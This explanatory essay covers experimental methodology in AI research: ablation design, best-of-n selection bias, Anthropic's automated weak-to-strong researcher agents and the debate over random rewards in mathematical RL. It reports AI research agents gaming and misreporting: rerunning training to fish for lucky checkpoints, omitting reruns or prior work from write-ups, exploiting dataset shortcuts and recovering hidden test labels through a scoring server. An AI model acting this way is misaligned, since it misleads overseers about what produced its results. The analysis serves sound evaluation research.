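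Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance. After failing to make progress, the agent repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely. It described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of the model saved during training). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some metrics. Sol also did such reruns but left them out of its write-up. According to the transcripts, both agents recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores. Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking, pursuing the score at the expense of the task, but they leave open how deliberate it was.

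Both agents also barely acknowledged the earlier work they had drawn on, and they described their mechanisms in detail even though the mechanisms had little effect. Owen and Bye say that the write-ups were not directly untrue. A reader would still have concluded that an elaborate new mechanism had produced the score.

Two newer models then attempted the task. Both had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so the task no longer tested invention. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO, which it did not mention in its account of the method. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, gave up after several negative experiments, and submitted a different method. The substantive change it credited as its main novelty contributed little to the score. This round shows that models newer than those of 2024 still misreport what produced their scores, but it covers a single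 research problem, so it can't show how often this happens.

### Lucky runs and misplaced credit

In its reruns, Fable 5 reported an improvement that did not exist. Fable 5.1 made a different kind of error by wrongly crediting a novel component for a score that may well have been sound.

Suppose a method has no effect, so that its runs score the same as the baseline on average, and the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. If Φ(x) is the chance that one run scores less than x points above the average, the chance that the best of n runs does so is Φ(x)ⁿ. Reporting only the best run therefore overstates the method's score, on average, by about 0.6 points for two runs, 1.2 for five, 1.5 for ten and 2.5 for a hundred.

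An agent with a baseline of 60 could thus expect to report 61.5 for a useless method. There is an 82% chance that the best of ten runs is at least one point above the average. If the baseline gets only one run, the useless method's best run has a ten in eleven chance of beating it, since each of the eleven runs is equally likely to score highest.

A fresh test reveals this error if it redraws whatever was lucky. If a checkpoint happened to suit the evaluation questions, its score will drop on new ones. But a training run can also get lucky in its starting weights or the order of its examples and produce a model that really is better, and that model will do well on new questions too. Crediting the method is still a mistake, which shows only when someone retrains from scratch and the score returns to about 60. Averaging the ten runs would have avoided the problem, because the average has a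 standard error of only about 0.3 points.

Rerunning the full method doesn't expose misplaced credit. Suppose a method adds 4.2 points, 4.0 from an ordinary change in the settings and 0.2 from the credited novelty. The full method will gain about 4.2 points every time, and the error will show only when someone removes the novelty, keeps the new settings, and sees that 4.0 points of the gain remain.

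The checks should come in that order, because a lucky score can distort an ablation. The useless method above had a best-of-ten score of 61.5. If an agent removes one component and trains once, it should expect about 60, so the component will appear to be worth 1.5 points. The same will happen with every other component, so a whole ablation table could show parts that only seem to contribute. Any system that searches over many versions runs this risk. In the 2026 version of The AI Scientist, each stage of experiments starts from the best-performing result of the previous stage, and the ablations come last. The winning version therefore needs new runs before anyone compares it with a reduced one.

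### Designing an ablation

A leave-one-out ablation starts from the full method and removes one component at a time. An add-one-in ablation starts from the baseline and adds one component at a time. They can give very different answers. Suppose the scores are as follows:

| Components | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither (baseline) | 60 |
| A alone | 64 |
| B alone | 64 |
| A and B | 65 |

Removing either A or B from the full method lowers the score by 1 point. Adding either one alone to the baseline raises it by 4 points. These separate gains add up to 8 points, but the full method gains only 5. The two components are largely redundant, perhaps because both stabilize training in different ways, so that either one alone provides most of the benefit. Someone who only tested removing each component might conclude that neither matters much and that most of the 5-point gain comes from somewhere else.

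The overlap is 65 − 64 − 64 + 60 = −3 points. It would be zero if the contributions added up. One way to divide the credit is to average each component's contribution over both orders in which they can be added. A adds 4 points if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, which averages 2.5, and the same is true of B. Game theorists call these averages Shapley values, and they add up to the total gain of 5 points. For an engineer, the table is more useful than these shares because it shows that one component can be removed with a loss of 1 point.

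The opposite pattern also occurs. If A alone and B alone both scored 60 and the pair scored 65, both components would appear useless in an add-one-in ablation, and each would appear responsible for the whole gain in a leave-one-out ablation. With only two components, it is best to run all four combinations. Ten components have 1,024 combinations, so researchers have to choose which to run, and they should at least test components together if they might do the same job.

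Removing a component usually removes other things too, such as parameters and computing time, so it is often better to replace it with something neutral of equal size. For StyleFusion, that would mean keeping the adapter and dropping the style labels. Matching parameters doesn't guarantee matching time, or vice versa, so a careful study may need one comparison for each. To match time, the denoising baseline could have trained for 20,000 steps instead of 10,000, which would have taken about as long as training the two-branch network. Epoch AI matched time for Sol in its wall-clock comparison, which together with excluding the reruns more than halved the result.

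The reduced version may also need different settings. In its denoising paper, the agent presents using the same learning rate and batch size throughout as a guarantee of fair comparison, but the comparison is fair only if those settings suit every version about equally well. Bjorck and colleagues' 110-layer network needed a far lower learning rate without batch normalization. An ablation at the higher rate would have shown only that the plain network fails at that rate, not how well it can do. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving each version the same number of attempts to find good settings. Choosing the best attempt can also select a lucky score, so the final comparison needs new runs with the settings fixed.

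Each version needs several seeds, the numbers that determine a run's random choices, and smaller effects need more of them. If runs vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, two runs of each version are enough to detect a 4-point difference, but a 1-point difference needs 18 runs of each to reach three times its standard error. When components are redundant, as in the example with A and B, each has a large effect when added to the baseline but a small one when removed from the full method, so leave-one-out ablation needs far more runs to detect it. An ablation with one seed could easily show no effect for either.

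### What an ablation cannot show

If both branches of the denoiser were given the same input and the gain disappeared across many runs, that would show that the linear layer matters and count against the mixture-of-experts explanation. It would not establish the agent's explanation, because the layer might make training easier for reasons unrelated to fine detail, or simply make the two branches different enough to specialise. An ablation tests whether a component is responsible for the gain, but a mechanism claim normally also names the property that makes the component work. Testing that part of the claim requires changing the property itself, as Santurkar and colleagues did when they kept the normalization layers and added noise to bring back the drift.

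For the denoiser, an experimenter could restrict the linear layer to rotating the plane. The branches would still receive different inputs, but neither input would be magnified. The gain should vanish if it depends on magnification and remain if different inputs are enough.

A null result also has limits. If removing a component changes nothing, the component may be useless, or another part may compensate for its absence, as B does for A. The result applies only to the conditions tested. A local branch that adds nothing to a model of 2D points might help with photographs, where fine detail and overall shape are easier to tell apart. The agent's paper suggests images as a next step, which would require repeating the ablation.

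## Anthropic's weak-to-strong agents: shortcuts that also pass out-of-distribution tests

In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, some shortcuts passed tests on data from a new source, which are supposed to expose them. The research agents in the experiment were working on weak-to-strong supervision, where a weak AI model labels the training data for a stronger one.

### Performance gap recovered

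Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proposed this set-up as a stand-in for a problem they expect later, when people will have to supervise AI systems whose work they can't fully judge. A small model plays the part of the human. The researchers train it on correct labels and let it label new examples, which it does with some mistakes. They train a large model, the student, on those labels. Then they train the same large model on correct labels to find out how well it could have done, which gives a ceiling. The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

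PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

In one of their experiments, the teacher was AlexNet, an old image network that classified 56.6% of ImageNet photographs correctly. The student was a simple classifier built on DINO, a model trained on unlabeled images. It reached 60.7% with AlexNet's labels and 63.7% with correct ones, so it gained 4.1 of a possible 7.1 points over its teacher, a PGR of about 0.58. A student built on a larger DINO model reached 64.2% with AlexNet's labels, but its PGR was only 0.42 because it reached 74.9% with correct ones. A student that does worse than its teacher gets a negative PGR.

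The teacher's accuracy sets the zero point of the scale, but the formula doesn't measure whether the student used the teacher's labels. A program that ignored them and found the right answers some other way could still score 1.

Burns and colleagues think a student can beat its teacher because it already has most of the relevant knowledge from pre-training, its first round of training on large amounts of data. On this view, the teacher's labels are needed only to bring that knowledge out. One rival explanation is that the knowledge would have come out without the teacher. Burns and colleagues warn that their language models' pre-training data probably included many of the test tasks in some form, which could make the knowledge unusually easy to bring out. Another rival explanation is that the method exploits a pattern in the dataset and needs neither the teacher nor the student's knowledge.

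### Nine agents and 800 hours

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with four billion. Each agent had its own workspace, and all nine shared findings and code. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), adds that each agent started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. The workspaces contained no correct labels. Agents sent their predictions to a server, which returned the PGR.

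There were three tasks, all with two possible answers. In the chat task, the student had to judge which of two replies was better. In the other two it had to judge whether a proposed solution to a mathematics or programming problem was correct. Each task had an ordinary test set and an out-of-distribution one:

| Task | Training and ordinary test | Out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
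| Mathematics | DAPO-Math-17K problems | Problems from the AIME competition, 2024 and 2025 |
| Coding | Easy to medium TACO problems | Harder TACO problems |

The agents did their main search on the chat task. Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four published methods on it, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 in computing and model fees, or $22 per agent-hour. By comparison, Burns and colleagues had usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap with the simplest method on a similar task with ChatGPT data.

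The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, so the 0.97 is not quite a held-out score. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set was in effect a validation set. Agents sometimes tried many random seeds and built on the model that happened to score best. They also used the scoring server to recover some of the hidden test labels.

### Taking the methods elsewhere

Wen and colleagues got cleaner evidence by applying two of the chat methods to mathematics and coding. They let the settings change but kept the same components. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which Anthropic puts at double the human baseline. The second method recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on coding.

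The researchers attribute that failure to the second method's heavy reliance on the student's zero-shot predictions, the answers the student gives before any training on the task. They measured these predictions as much weaker on code than on mathematics, but did not test whether that difference caused the failure. Mathematics and coding differ in many other ways, and Wen and colleagues report no experiment that changed only the predictions. For instance, they could have corrupted the student's mathematics predictions until they were as poor as its coding predictions, then checked whether the method also failed on mathematics. They also say that a method's transfer depends on which of the model's abilities it exploits. That is plausible, but with two methods and two new tasks, it is closer to a description of the results than to a tested explanation.

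Anthropic also used its production training system to try a method called EM Posterior on Claude Sonnet 4. The method had scored 0.78 on the chat task, but here it improved the held-out result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

EM Posterior corrects the teacher's labels before the student trains on them. It takes the strong model's own preference between two replies, estimates how reliable the teacher is on examples of that kind, and combines the two with Bayes' rule. Suppose the strong model gives reply A an 80% chance of being better, but the teacher chose B, and the teacher is right 70% of the time. The odds in favor of A are

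(0.8 / 0.2) × (0.3 / 0.7) ≈ 1.7

so the corrected label gives A a probability of 63% and overrules the teacher. If the strong model had no preference, the first fraction would be 1 and A would get 30%. The method would then just repeat the teacher's choice, with the teacher's usual reliability attached.

According to Wen and colleagues, something like this happened in production, where the model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect they elicited the preferences poorly, since they asked only for a one-token choice between A and B and had not tried letting the model reason first or scoring the replies in a richer way. This explanation fits how the method works, but it is also untested. If better-elicited preferences still produced no gain, that would count against it.

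### The most frequent answer

On mathematics and coding, agents also found ways to score well that used neither the teacher's nor the student's abilities, which is why Wen and colleagues had kept those two tasks out of the main search. They report that high-scoring methods that exploited patterns in the two datasets also succeeded on the out-of-distribution data, so out-of-distribution tests alone could not detect them.

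The mathematics dataset had several proposed solutions to each problem, and one agent noticed that the most common final answer was usually right. Anthropic reports that the agent skipped the teacher and told the strong model always to choose the most common answer.

In an invented example, a problem has eight proposed solutions, of which five end in 42, two in 36 and one in 40. The rule marks the five ending in 42 correct and the other three wrong, without using the working or the teacher's labels. Suppose the teacher labels 60% of the solutions correctly, the ceiling is 85%, and the rule gets 82%. The PGR is then 22/25, or 0.88. On harder competition problems, the three figures might be 55%, 75% and 71%, for a PGR of 0.80. These results would look like a strong student learning from a weak teacher and applying what it learned to a new source of problems.

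The rule probably survives the change of source because correct solutions reach the same answer, while wrong ones reach different answers. If the models that wrote the solutions solve a problem 40% of the time, and no particular wrong answer turns up more than 15% of the time, the right answer will usually be the most common one in a large enough sample, even though most solutions are wrong. The rule fails only on problems where the models tend to make the same mistake. The out-of-distribution test changed where the problems came from but not this pattern of agreement, which the shortcut depended on.

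In the coding data, an agent worked out how to group the solutions by the model that had written them, and which groups were more often correct. Wen and colleagues had tried to prevent shortcuts by taking solutions from several language models, so that no single model's style would give the answers away, and by balancing correct and incorrect solutions at every level of difficulty, so that a program couldn't do well by calling the hard ones wrong. If the same models wrote the solutions to the harder problems, as seems likely, grouping them by model would work there too. Agents also wrote tests for the solutions and ran them, which bypasses the teacher and the student on problems of any difficulty. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that picked the common answer or ran the code.

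Passing the out-of-distribution test on these tasks therefore barely changes the odds that a method is a real weak-to-strong method rather than a shortcut. Ablation may not help either. Wen and colleagues say their agents ran many ablations and dropped most components that contributed nothing, but an ablation judged by PGR would keep the most-frequent-answer rule, because removing it lowers the score. Looking at how the methods got their answers revealed the shortcuts.

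The transfer results for the two chat methods are more credible. The agents found those methods on data without repeated final answers, and nobody could add a component when moving them to mathematics, so the 0.94 is unlikely to come from counting answers. This does not show that it comes from the teacher's labels.

Wen and colleagues recommend letting agents work on several domains at once and testing the results on entirely new datasets. In a follow-up by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the agents had to improve several safety benchmarks together. These measures should help, provided the new datasets aren't built in the same way as the old ones. The shortcut would probably pass again on a third collection of mathematics problems with a dozen sampled solutions each.

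A dataset without the pattern would expose the shortcut, and one already exists. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) filtered GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, so that each problem has one correct and one incorrect solution. Each answer then appears only once, so the most-frequent-answer rule can only guess, and its accuracy drops to 50%. A method that judges the solutions themselves keeps its accuracy. The change also makes the test more realistic. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found that comparing several answers to the same problem raises accuracy, but they chose not to do this at test time because a real task might come with only one answer to judge.

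### A check with random labels

Another way to test whether a method uses its teacher is to make the teacher useless. The following check is an illustration, and Wen and colleagues report no such experiment.

Once the method is finished, the experimenter shuffles the teacher's labels, along with the teacher's confidence in them, among the training examples. This keeps the proportions of the labels the same but removes any relation between a label and its example. Everything else, including the test data, stays unchanged. The PGR formula should still use the original teacher's accuracy, because using the accuracy of the shuffled labels would lower the zero point and inflate the student's score.

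The new labels have to be independent of the truth, and adding random errors isn't enough. Burns and colleagues took correct labels and flipped some at random until they were only as accurate as a weak teacher. Students trained on them were far more accurate than the labels, because errors without a pattern are hard to learn and tend to cancel out. An experimenter who used such labels and saw a good score might wrongly conclude that the teacher didn't matter.

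Suppose the teacher's accuracy is 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the method reaches 79%, a PGR of 0.95. If the student learns the task from the teacher's labels, shuffling them should lower its accuracy to about 50%, a PGR of −0.5. The most-frequent-answer rule's score would not change. If the student's accuracy comes from its own knowledge, it should also stay fairly high. At 77%, for example, the PGR would be 0.85, and the link between labels and examples would account for only two of the method's 19 points above the teacher.

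That last possibility is worth taking seriously. Shrivastava and colleagues put a few examples with random labels into a language model's prompt and asked it to judge new ones. Depending on the dataset, this recovered 53–93% of the performance gap between a prompt with no examples and one with many correctly labelled examples. Even with worthless labels, the examples make the task and the answer format clear. On Alpaca, where the model picks the better of two replies, a single randomly labelled example came within one percentage point of correct labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet that was trained without human supervision. On average it scored about as well as one trained with human labels, although it did worse on mathematics and code.

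In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested hundreds of pre-training checkpoints from two families of language models. They found that students began to beat their teachers only after enough pre-training, so the student's knowledge is necessary, at least in these models. Their mathematical analysis also assumes a teacher that is better than chance, but it doesn't show that the gain would disappear without one.

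Whether a student needs its teacher's labels can depend on the task. The DINO student had never seen a class label, so it must have learned from AlexNet which of ImageNet's 1,000 names goes with which kind of picture. If the labels were shuffled, its accuracy would be about 0.1%. But a language model that has read millions of conversations may be able to tell a good reply from a bad one without a teacher.

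A drop in the score is harder to interpret than a score that holds. For example, one of the agents' methods, which reached 0.93 on the chat task, begins with a probe, a simple classifier that searches the student's internal activations for a direction along which "A is better" and "B is better" get opposite values. The method finds this direction without labels, then uses the teacher's labels to decide which end means "better", picking the end that agrees with the teacher more often. If the labels are shuffled, that choice is random, so one run might be right 80% of the time and the next, with the direction reversed, only 20%. The 50% average would suggest that the student had learned the task from the teacher, even though shuffling had removed only one yes-or-no answer, which end means "better". The experimenter should therefore look at each run separately, or supply the correct orientation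 and shuffle the labels in the other places the method uses them, which are weighting examples and a first round of training.

The write-up calls what the probe finds a "truth direction", which is itself a claim about mechanism. Canavan and colleagues give reason to doubt that claim. They tested this type of probe and several other techniques on political statements that differed in both accuracy and political leaning. Most techniques picked up the leaning, even when the prompt asked about accuracy, because the leaning was more prominent in the model. In chat data, the prominent feature could be a reply's length or polish. Pairs of replies in which the worse one is longer and more polished would help distinguish a truth direction from a direction for length or polish.

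Random labels might also ruin a student that would have done well on its own, if the method trains it heavily on the labels it receives. A second run can address this by replacing the teacher's labels with the student's own zero-shot predictions. If the score holds, the teacher wasn't needed. In a similar experiment, Shrivastava and colleagues trained models on the models' own zero-shot predictions, after removing contradictions among them. The results nearly matched training on correct labels on Alpaca and GSM8K, but not on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The match also depended on small training sets of about 2,000 examples. With about 30,000, correct labels gave better results, probably because the models were then learning something new. A PGR near 1 is therefore easier to reach without a teacher when the ceiling comes from a small training set.

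For the mathematics task, the predictions are as follows:

| Change | If the teacher's labels do the work | If the student's own knowledge does | If the most-frequent-answer rule does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Falls to chance | Mostly holds, unless the labels do damage | Holds |
| Student's own predictions as labels | Falls | Holds | Holds |
| One correct and one incorrect solution per problem | Holds | Holds | Falls to chance |

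The last row is needed because shuffling the labels cannot separate the student's knowledge from the shortcut. Real methods may well fall between the columns. For example, EM Posterior is designed to use both the teacher's labels and the strong model's preferences, and it relies more on the preferences when the teacher is unreliable.

A method that turned out to rely on the student's own knowledge would be legitimate, since Wen and colleagues allow such methods and one of their hand-tuned baselines uses no teacher. But it would be a different discovery, and an engineer would expect it to fail wherever the strong model's own judgment is poor. Improving the teacher would do little to fix this. The method would also be less useful for the problem Burns and colleagues had in mind, because the human supervisor would have little influence over what the stronger model learned.

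## Random rewards in mathematical training: tests that tell rival explanations apart

Human researchers have already run a test similar to the random-label check proposed for Anthropic's agents. In 2025, they trained a language model to do mathematics using random rewards instead of rewards for correct answers, and it still made most of the improvement that rewarding correct answers had produced. Several groups then proposed explanations and designed tests to decide between them.

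### Rewards from an answer key

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several responses to a problem, and the program gives each one a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the key and 0 if it doesn't. Training then makes the rewarded responses more likely and the others less likely. A popular algorithm for this, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each response with the others in its group:

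advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation

If 4 of 16 responses are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each right response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

Researchers often test the trained model on MATH-500, a separate set of 500 competition-style problems. When the score rose, many took it as a sign that rewarding the model only for right answers had taught it to reason better, though this is a claim about mechanism that rests on a held-out score.

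In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how the reward affects training by changing it alone. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematical model with seven billion parameters that scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
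| Nothing (a coin toss) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss produced 74% as much gain as correct rewards, so most of the improvement did not need the answer key. If most of the rewarded responses happen to be right, most of the penalised ones are right too, and the advantages in each group add up to zero. A high share of right answers among the rewarded responses therefore does not explain why random rewards work.

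### The rival explanations

Shao and colleagues suspect that the cause is clipping, which limits how far one round of GRPO training can change a token's probability. With the usual setting, the algorithm stops raising the probability once it exceeds 1.2 times its old value, and stops lowering it once it falls below 0.8 times. Between these limits, random pushes up and down cancel on average. Outside them, only pushes back toward the old value remain.

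Clipping favours tokens that are already likely. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. Its upper limit would be 1.02, which it cannot reach, so clipping never leaves a net downward push. If its probability falls below its lower limit of 0.68, clipping leaves a net upward push. A token at 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, so it is pushed up if it falls below 0.4 and down if it rises above 0.6.

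Qwen already had a useful habit before training. It wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28% for answers without code. With random rewards, the share of answers with code eventually rose to 95.6%. If both accuracy rates had stayed the same, that increase alone would have raised overall accuracy by about 10 points, roughly half of the gain. Shao and colleagues present code as a case study and accept that other habits may contribute.

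Wu, Zhang and colleagues think Qwen had memorised the test problems. Qwen was trained on huge amounts of web text, including sites that publish benchmark problems with their solutions. The researchers accept that clipping makes already likely outputs more likely, but argue that on MATH-500 those outputs are remembered answers. Because the two explanations overlap, a test of clipping alone can't distinguish between them.

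In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) reject both explanations and attribute the gains to the model's strength. A strong model's responses are mostly right, so random rewards should misdirect less of its training. They calculate the expected damage as n(G − n)/G, where G is the number of responses and n is the number that are right. For 16 responses, the expected damage is 4 if 8 are right and 1.75 if 14 are right.

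The formula gives the same 1.75 when only two responses are right. This figure also equals the entire push that correct rewards would have given the right responses, so on average random rewards provide none of that push, however strong the model is. A further theorem divides the damage between right responses that go unrewarded and wrong ones that get rewarded, without changing the total. The calculation may explain why strong models fluctuate less in training, but not why their scores rise.

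Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mirage or Method?* that the fit between model and task matters more than contamination (test problems in the training data). They measure fit by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time, its pass@8 on that problem is 94%, so a model can fit a task well and still have a modest score.

The starting score may also have been too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model with better reasoning should at least beat what ordinary prompting alone achieves. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up to the original work, an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points with no training. Wu, Zhang and colleagues also found that Qwen did much better without the standard chat template, the fixed text that marks a conversation's turns. Much of the apparent gain from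 training only brought the model up to that level. Random rewards may therefore have mostly taught it to handle the format.

### Other models

Shao and colleagues repeated the training on eight more models. Random rewards rarely helped those from the Llama and OLMo families. Wu, Wang and colleagues found that random rewards lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on MATH-500 from 32.5% to 26.8%, while correct rewards raised it to 38.6%.

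Random rewards clearly do not improve every model. But Llama's failures do little to tell the explanations apart, because every explanation predicts them. Llama had no useful coding habit, showed little sign of having memorised the problems, and was weaker at mathematics.

Chen and colleagues tested random rewards on a stronger Llama model that had been further trained on a reasoning model's outputs. Its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps. This fits their explanation, but they note that both the original Llama and the reasoning model showed signs of contamination on MATH-500, so memorisation could have contributed. Their other new example, QwQ-32B, comes from the makers of Qwen.

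They also trained a smaller Qwen-Math model, possibly contaminated too, and saw no comparable gain. Shao and colleagues did see the small model improve, though slowly. Even if it hadn't, contamination could still cause the gain in models that do improve.

### Partial prompts and fresh arithmetic

Wu, Zhang and colleagues tested directly for memorisation by giving models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and letting them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases, while Llama-3.1-8B did so in 3.8%. Qwen also answered 53.6% of the truncated problems correctly, more than the 49.4% that Shao and colleagues measured on complete problems with the default prompt. On a newer benchmark, the May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, neither model completed any problem exactly, and Qwen answered 2% correctly.

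This leaves little doubt that MATH-500 is not a held-out test for Qwen, but it doesn't show that recall caused the gain. A model that remembers many problems could still improve by writing more code.

The same researchers built RandomCalculation to test whether the gain would persist on problems that Qwen could not have memorised. A program combined whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, into expressions that take 1 to 20 arithmetic steps to solve, with 1,000 problems of each length. The researchers used the five-step and ten-step sets, with 700 problems for training and 300 for testing.

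Many of the answers are long decimals that a model almost never matches exactly, so a right-or-wrong reward would nearly always be zero. The researchers replaced it with a graded one. If a is the model's answer and b the correct one, then, leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

For a correct answer of 200, an answer of 200.5 earns about 0.75 and an answer of 210 about 0.48.

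With correct rewards, Qwen improved steadily and passed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought no reliable gain. Reversing the rewards made performance collapse. Wu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that contamination explains the original result, because if general mathematical strength explained it, random rewards should have helped on new problems too.

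The experiment does not fully support that conclusion, because the new problems differ from MATH-500 in other ways besides being new. They are long numerical calculations, and on the ten-step problems a typical token has a probability of around 0.5. By the researchers' own argument, that is too low for clipping to amplify. Poor fit between the model and these problems could therefore also explain the failure. A test of memorisation should use new problems that otherwise resemble the old ones as closely as possible.

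Wu, Wang and colleagues tested models that could never complete truncated problems from Operation, one part of the reasoning benchmark KOR-Bench, but often solved the full problems within several attempts. On these problems, contamination therefore predicts no gain from random rewards, while fit predicts a gain. With random rewards, Qwen2.5-7B's score on Operation rose from 27.2% to 53.6%, and Llama, whose MATH-500 score had fallen, rose from 60.4% to 69.2%. On the benchmark's logic, cipher and puzzle problems, where both models fit poorly, the changes ranged from −5.2 to +0.4 points.

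This is good evidence that random rewards can help without contamination. But rewarding format alone raised Llama's score on Operation by 8.4 points and Qwen's by 10.0, so format could account for nearly all of Llama's gain from random rewards and part of Qwen's. Fit is also more a description of when random rewards help than of how they help.

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied random rewards to checkpoints from different points in OLMo-2's original training and found gains on freshly generated school-style arithmetic. For one checkpoint, accuracy rose by an average of 26.8 points from a starting score of 13.5%. Memorised answers can't explain this gain because the problems were new, and the checkpoint's existing ability can't explain it because the starting score was so low.

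But the effect was erratic. Four of the eight runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, so the other four ended, on average, not far from where they began. Across twelve checkpoints from the same stage of training, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded +10 at only three.

### Changing the clipping and the coding habit

Shao and colleagues switched clipping off in the code in one set-up. In two others, they updated the model only once per batch of responses, so probabilities never moved far enough to reach the clipping limits. With clipping, random rewards raised scores by about 21 points and increased the use of code. Without it, they produced no robust improvement in 650 steps. But the results of further runs without clipping varied widely with the random seed, and some runs reached high scores.

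Chen and colleagues saw nearly the opposite when they ran both versions several times. Scores often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping affected no more than 0.2% of tokens at any point, and they calculate that the unclipped training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. They conclude that clipping can't be causing the gain.

The factor of 17 is weaker evidence than it looks, because random pushes largely cancel while a bias accumulates. As a rough illustration, 300 independent random pushes of size 17 typically add up to about 17 × √300, or 294, while 300 pushes of size 1 in the same direction add up to 300. The runs that improved without clipping are better evidence. They show that a gain doesn't require clipping, though clipping could still make one more likely.

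Oertell, Zhan and colleagues replaced the whole algorithm, GRPO, with two alternatives, RLoo and REBEL. Under both, Qwen's performance stayed flat with random rewards and improved with correct ones. With random rewards, GRPO raised performance with one seed and lowered it with another. They then tried GRPO on a toy problem where two choices had the same average reward, and it drifted towards whichever choice was more likely at the start.

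The toy problem shows that the bias can arise without a language model, but not how much of Qwen's gain the bias explains. GRPO also differs from the two alternatives in more than clipping. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy* (2025) reports that removing the upper clipping limit makes a model's choices more varied, while removing the lower one makes them less varied. Switching off clipping therefore removes two opposing effects at once.

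The coding habit is easier to manipulate. Shao and colleagues forced every response to begin with a sentence announcing a solution in Python. Without any training, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.4% to 64.4% and lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's from 36.8% to 15.2%. The habit alone can therefore raise Qwen's score.

To test whether the gain depends on the habit, they withheld rewards from any response containing the word "python". Rewards for format then stopped helping Qwen, as the explanation predicts. Rewards for wrong answers helped as much as before on MATH-500, but less on harder benchmarks. Code is therefore at most part of the explanation. The code explanation may also not be clearly separate from memory, since Wu, Zhang and colleagues found Python code in some of the solutions Qwen produced from truncated problems.

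### Intervening inside the model

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, tried to locate the memorised answers in the network. They compared Qwen before and after training with spurious rewards and identified layers 18 to 20 as where recall begins. They then restored part of these layers to their original weights, leaving the rest of the trained model unchanged.

On the MATH-500 problems they classed as leaked, accuracy fell from 98% to 86%. The untrained model scored 78% on these problems, so the reset removed 12 of the 20 points that training had added. On LiveMathBench, accuracy stayed at 70%. If the layers had held a general improvement in reasoning, the reset should have lowered accuracy there too.

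The result supports memorisation, but the choice of problems weakens that support. Yan and colleagues treated questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards. Questions the model got right because its coding or formatting had improved would also meet that definition. And since the problems were chosen because the trained model gets them right, an intervention can do little except lower the score.

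In a second experiment, a detector weakened selected units only when it found signs of recall. Accuracy on 128 newly solved MATH-500 problems fell from 100% to 85%, while scores did not change on AIME 2025 (recent competition problems) and LiveMathBench, where the detector never fired. The unchanged scores show that the detector is selective, but they can't show how weakening the units would affect reasoning on new problems. The reset of the layers is the better test of that effect.

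### Identical training for two models

Under the explanation based on strength, a strong model benefits from random rewards because it writes better responses. Mao and colleagues tested this by giving two OLMo-2 checkpoints the same responses with the same random rewards. The first checkpoint came from the end of general pre-training and scored 2.5%. The second had slightly more training, on a mixture with more task-focused material, and scored 13.5%.

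When both checkpoints trained on responses written by the first, the first gained 0.6 points on average over 16 runs and the second gained 4.5. When they trained on responses written by the second, they gained 2.9 and 13.7 points respectively. Both gained more from the better responses, as Chen and colleagues would expect. But the second checkpoint gained more than the first from the same responses, so the gain also depends on something about the learner.

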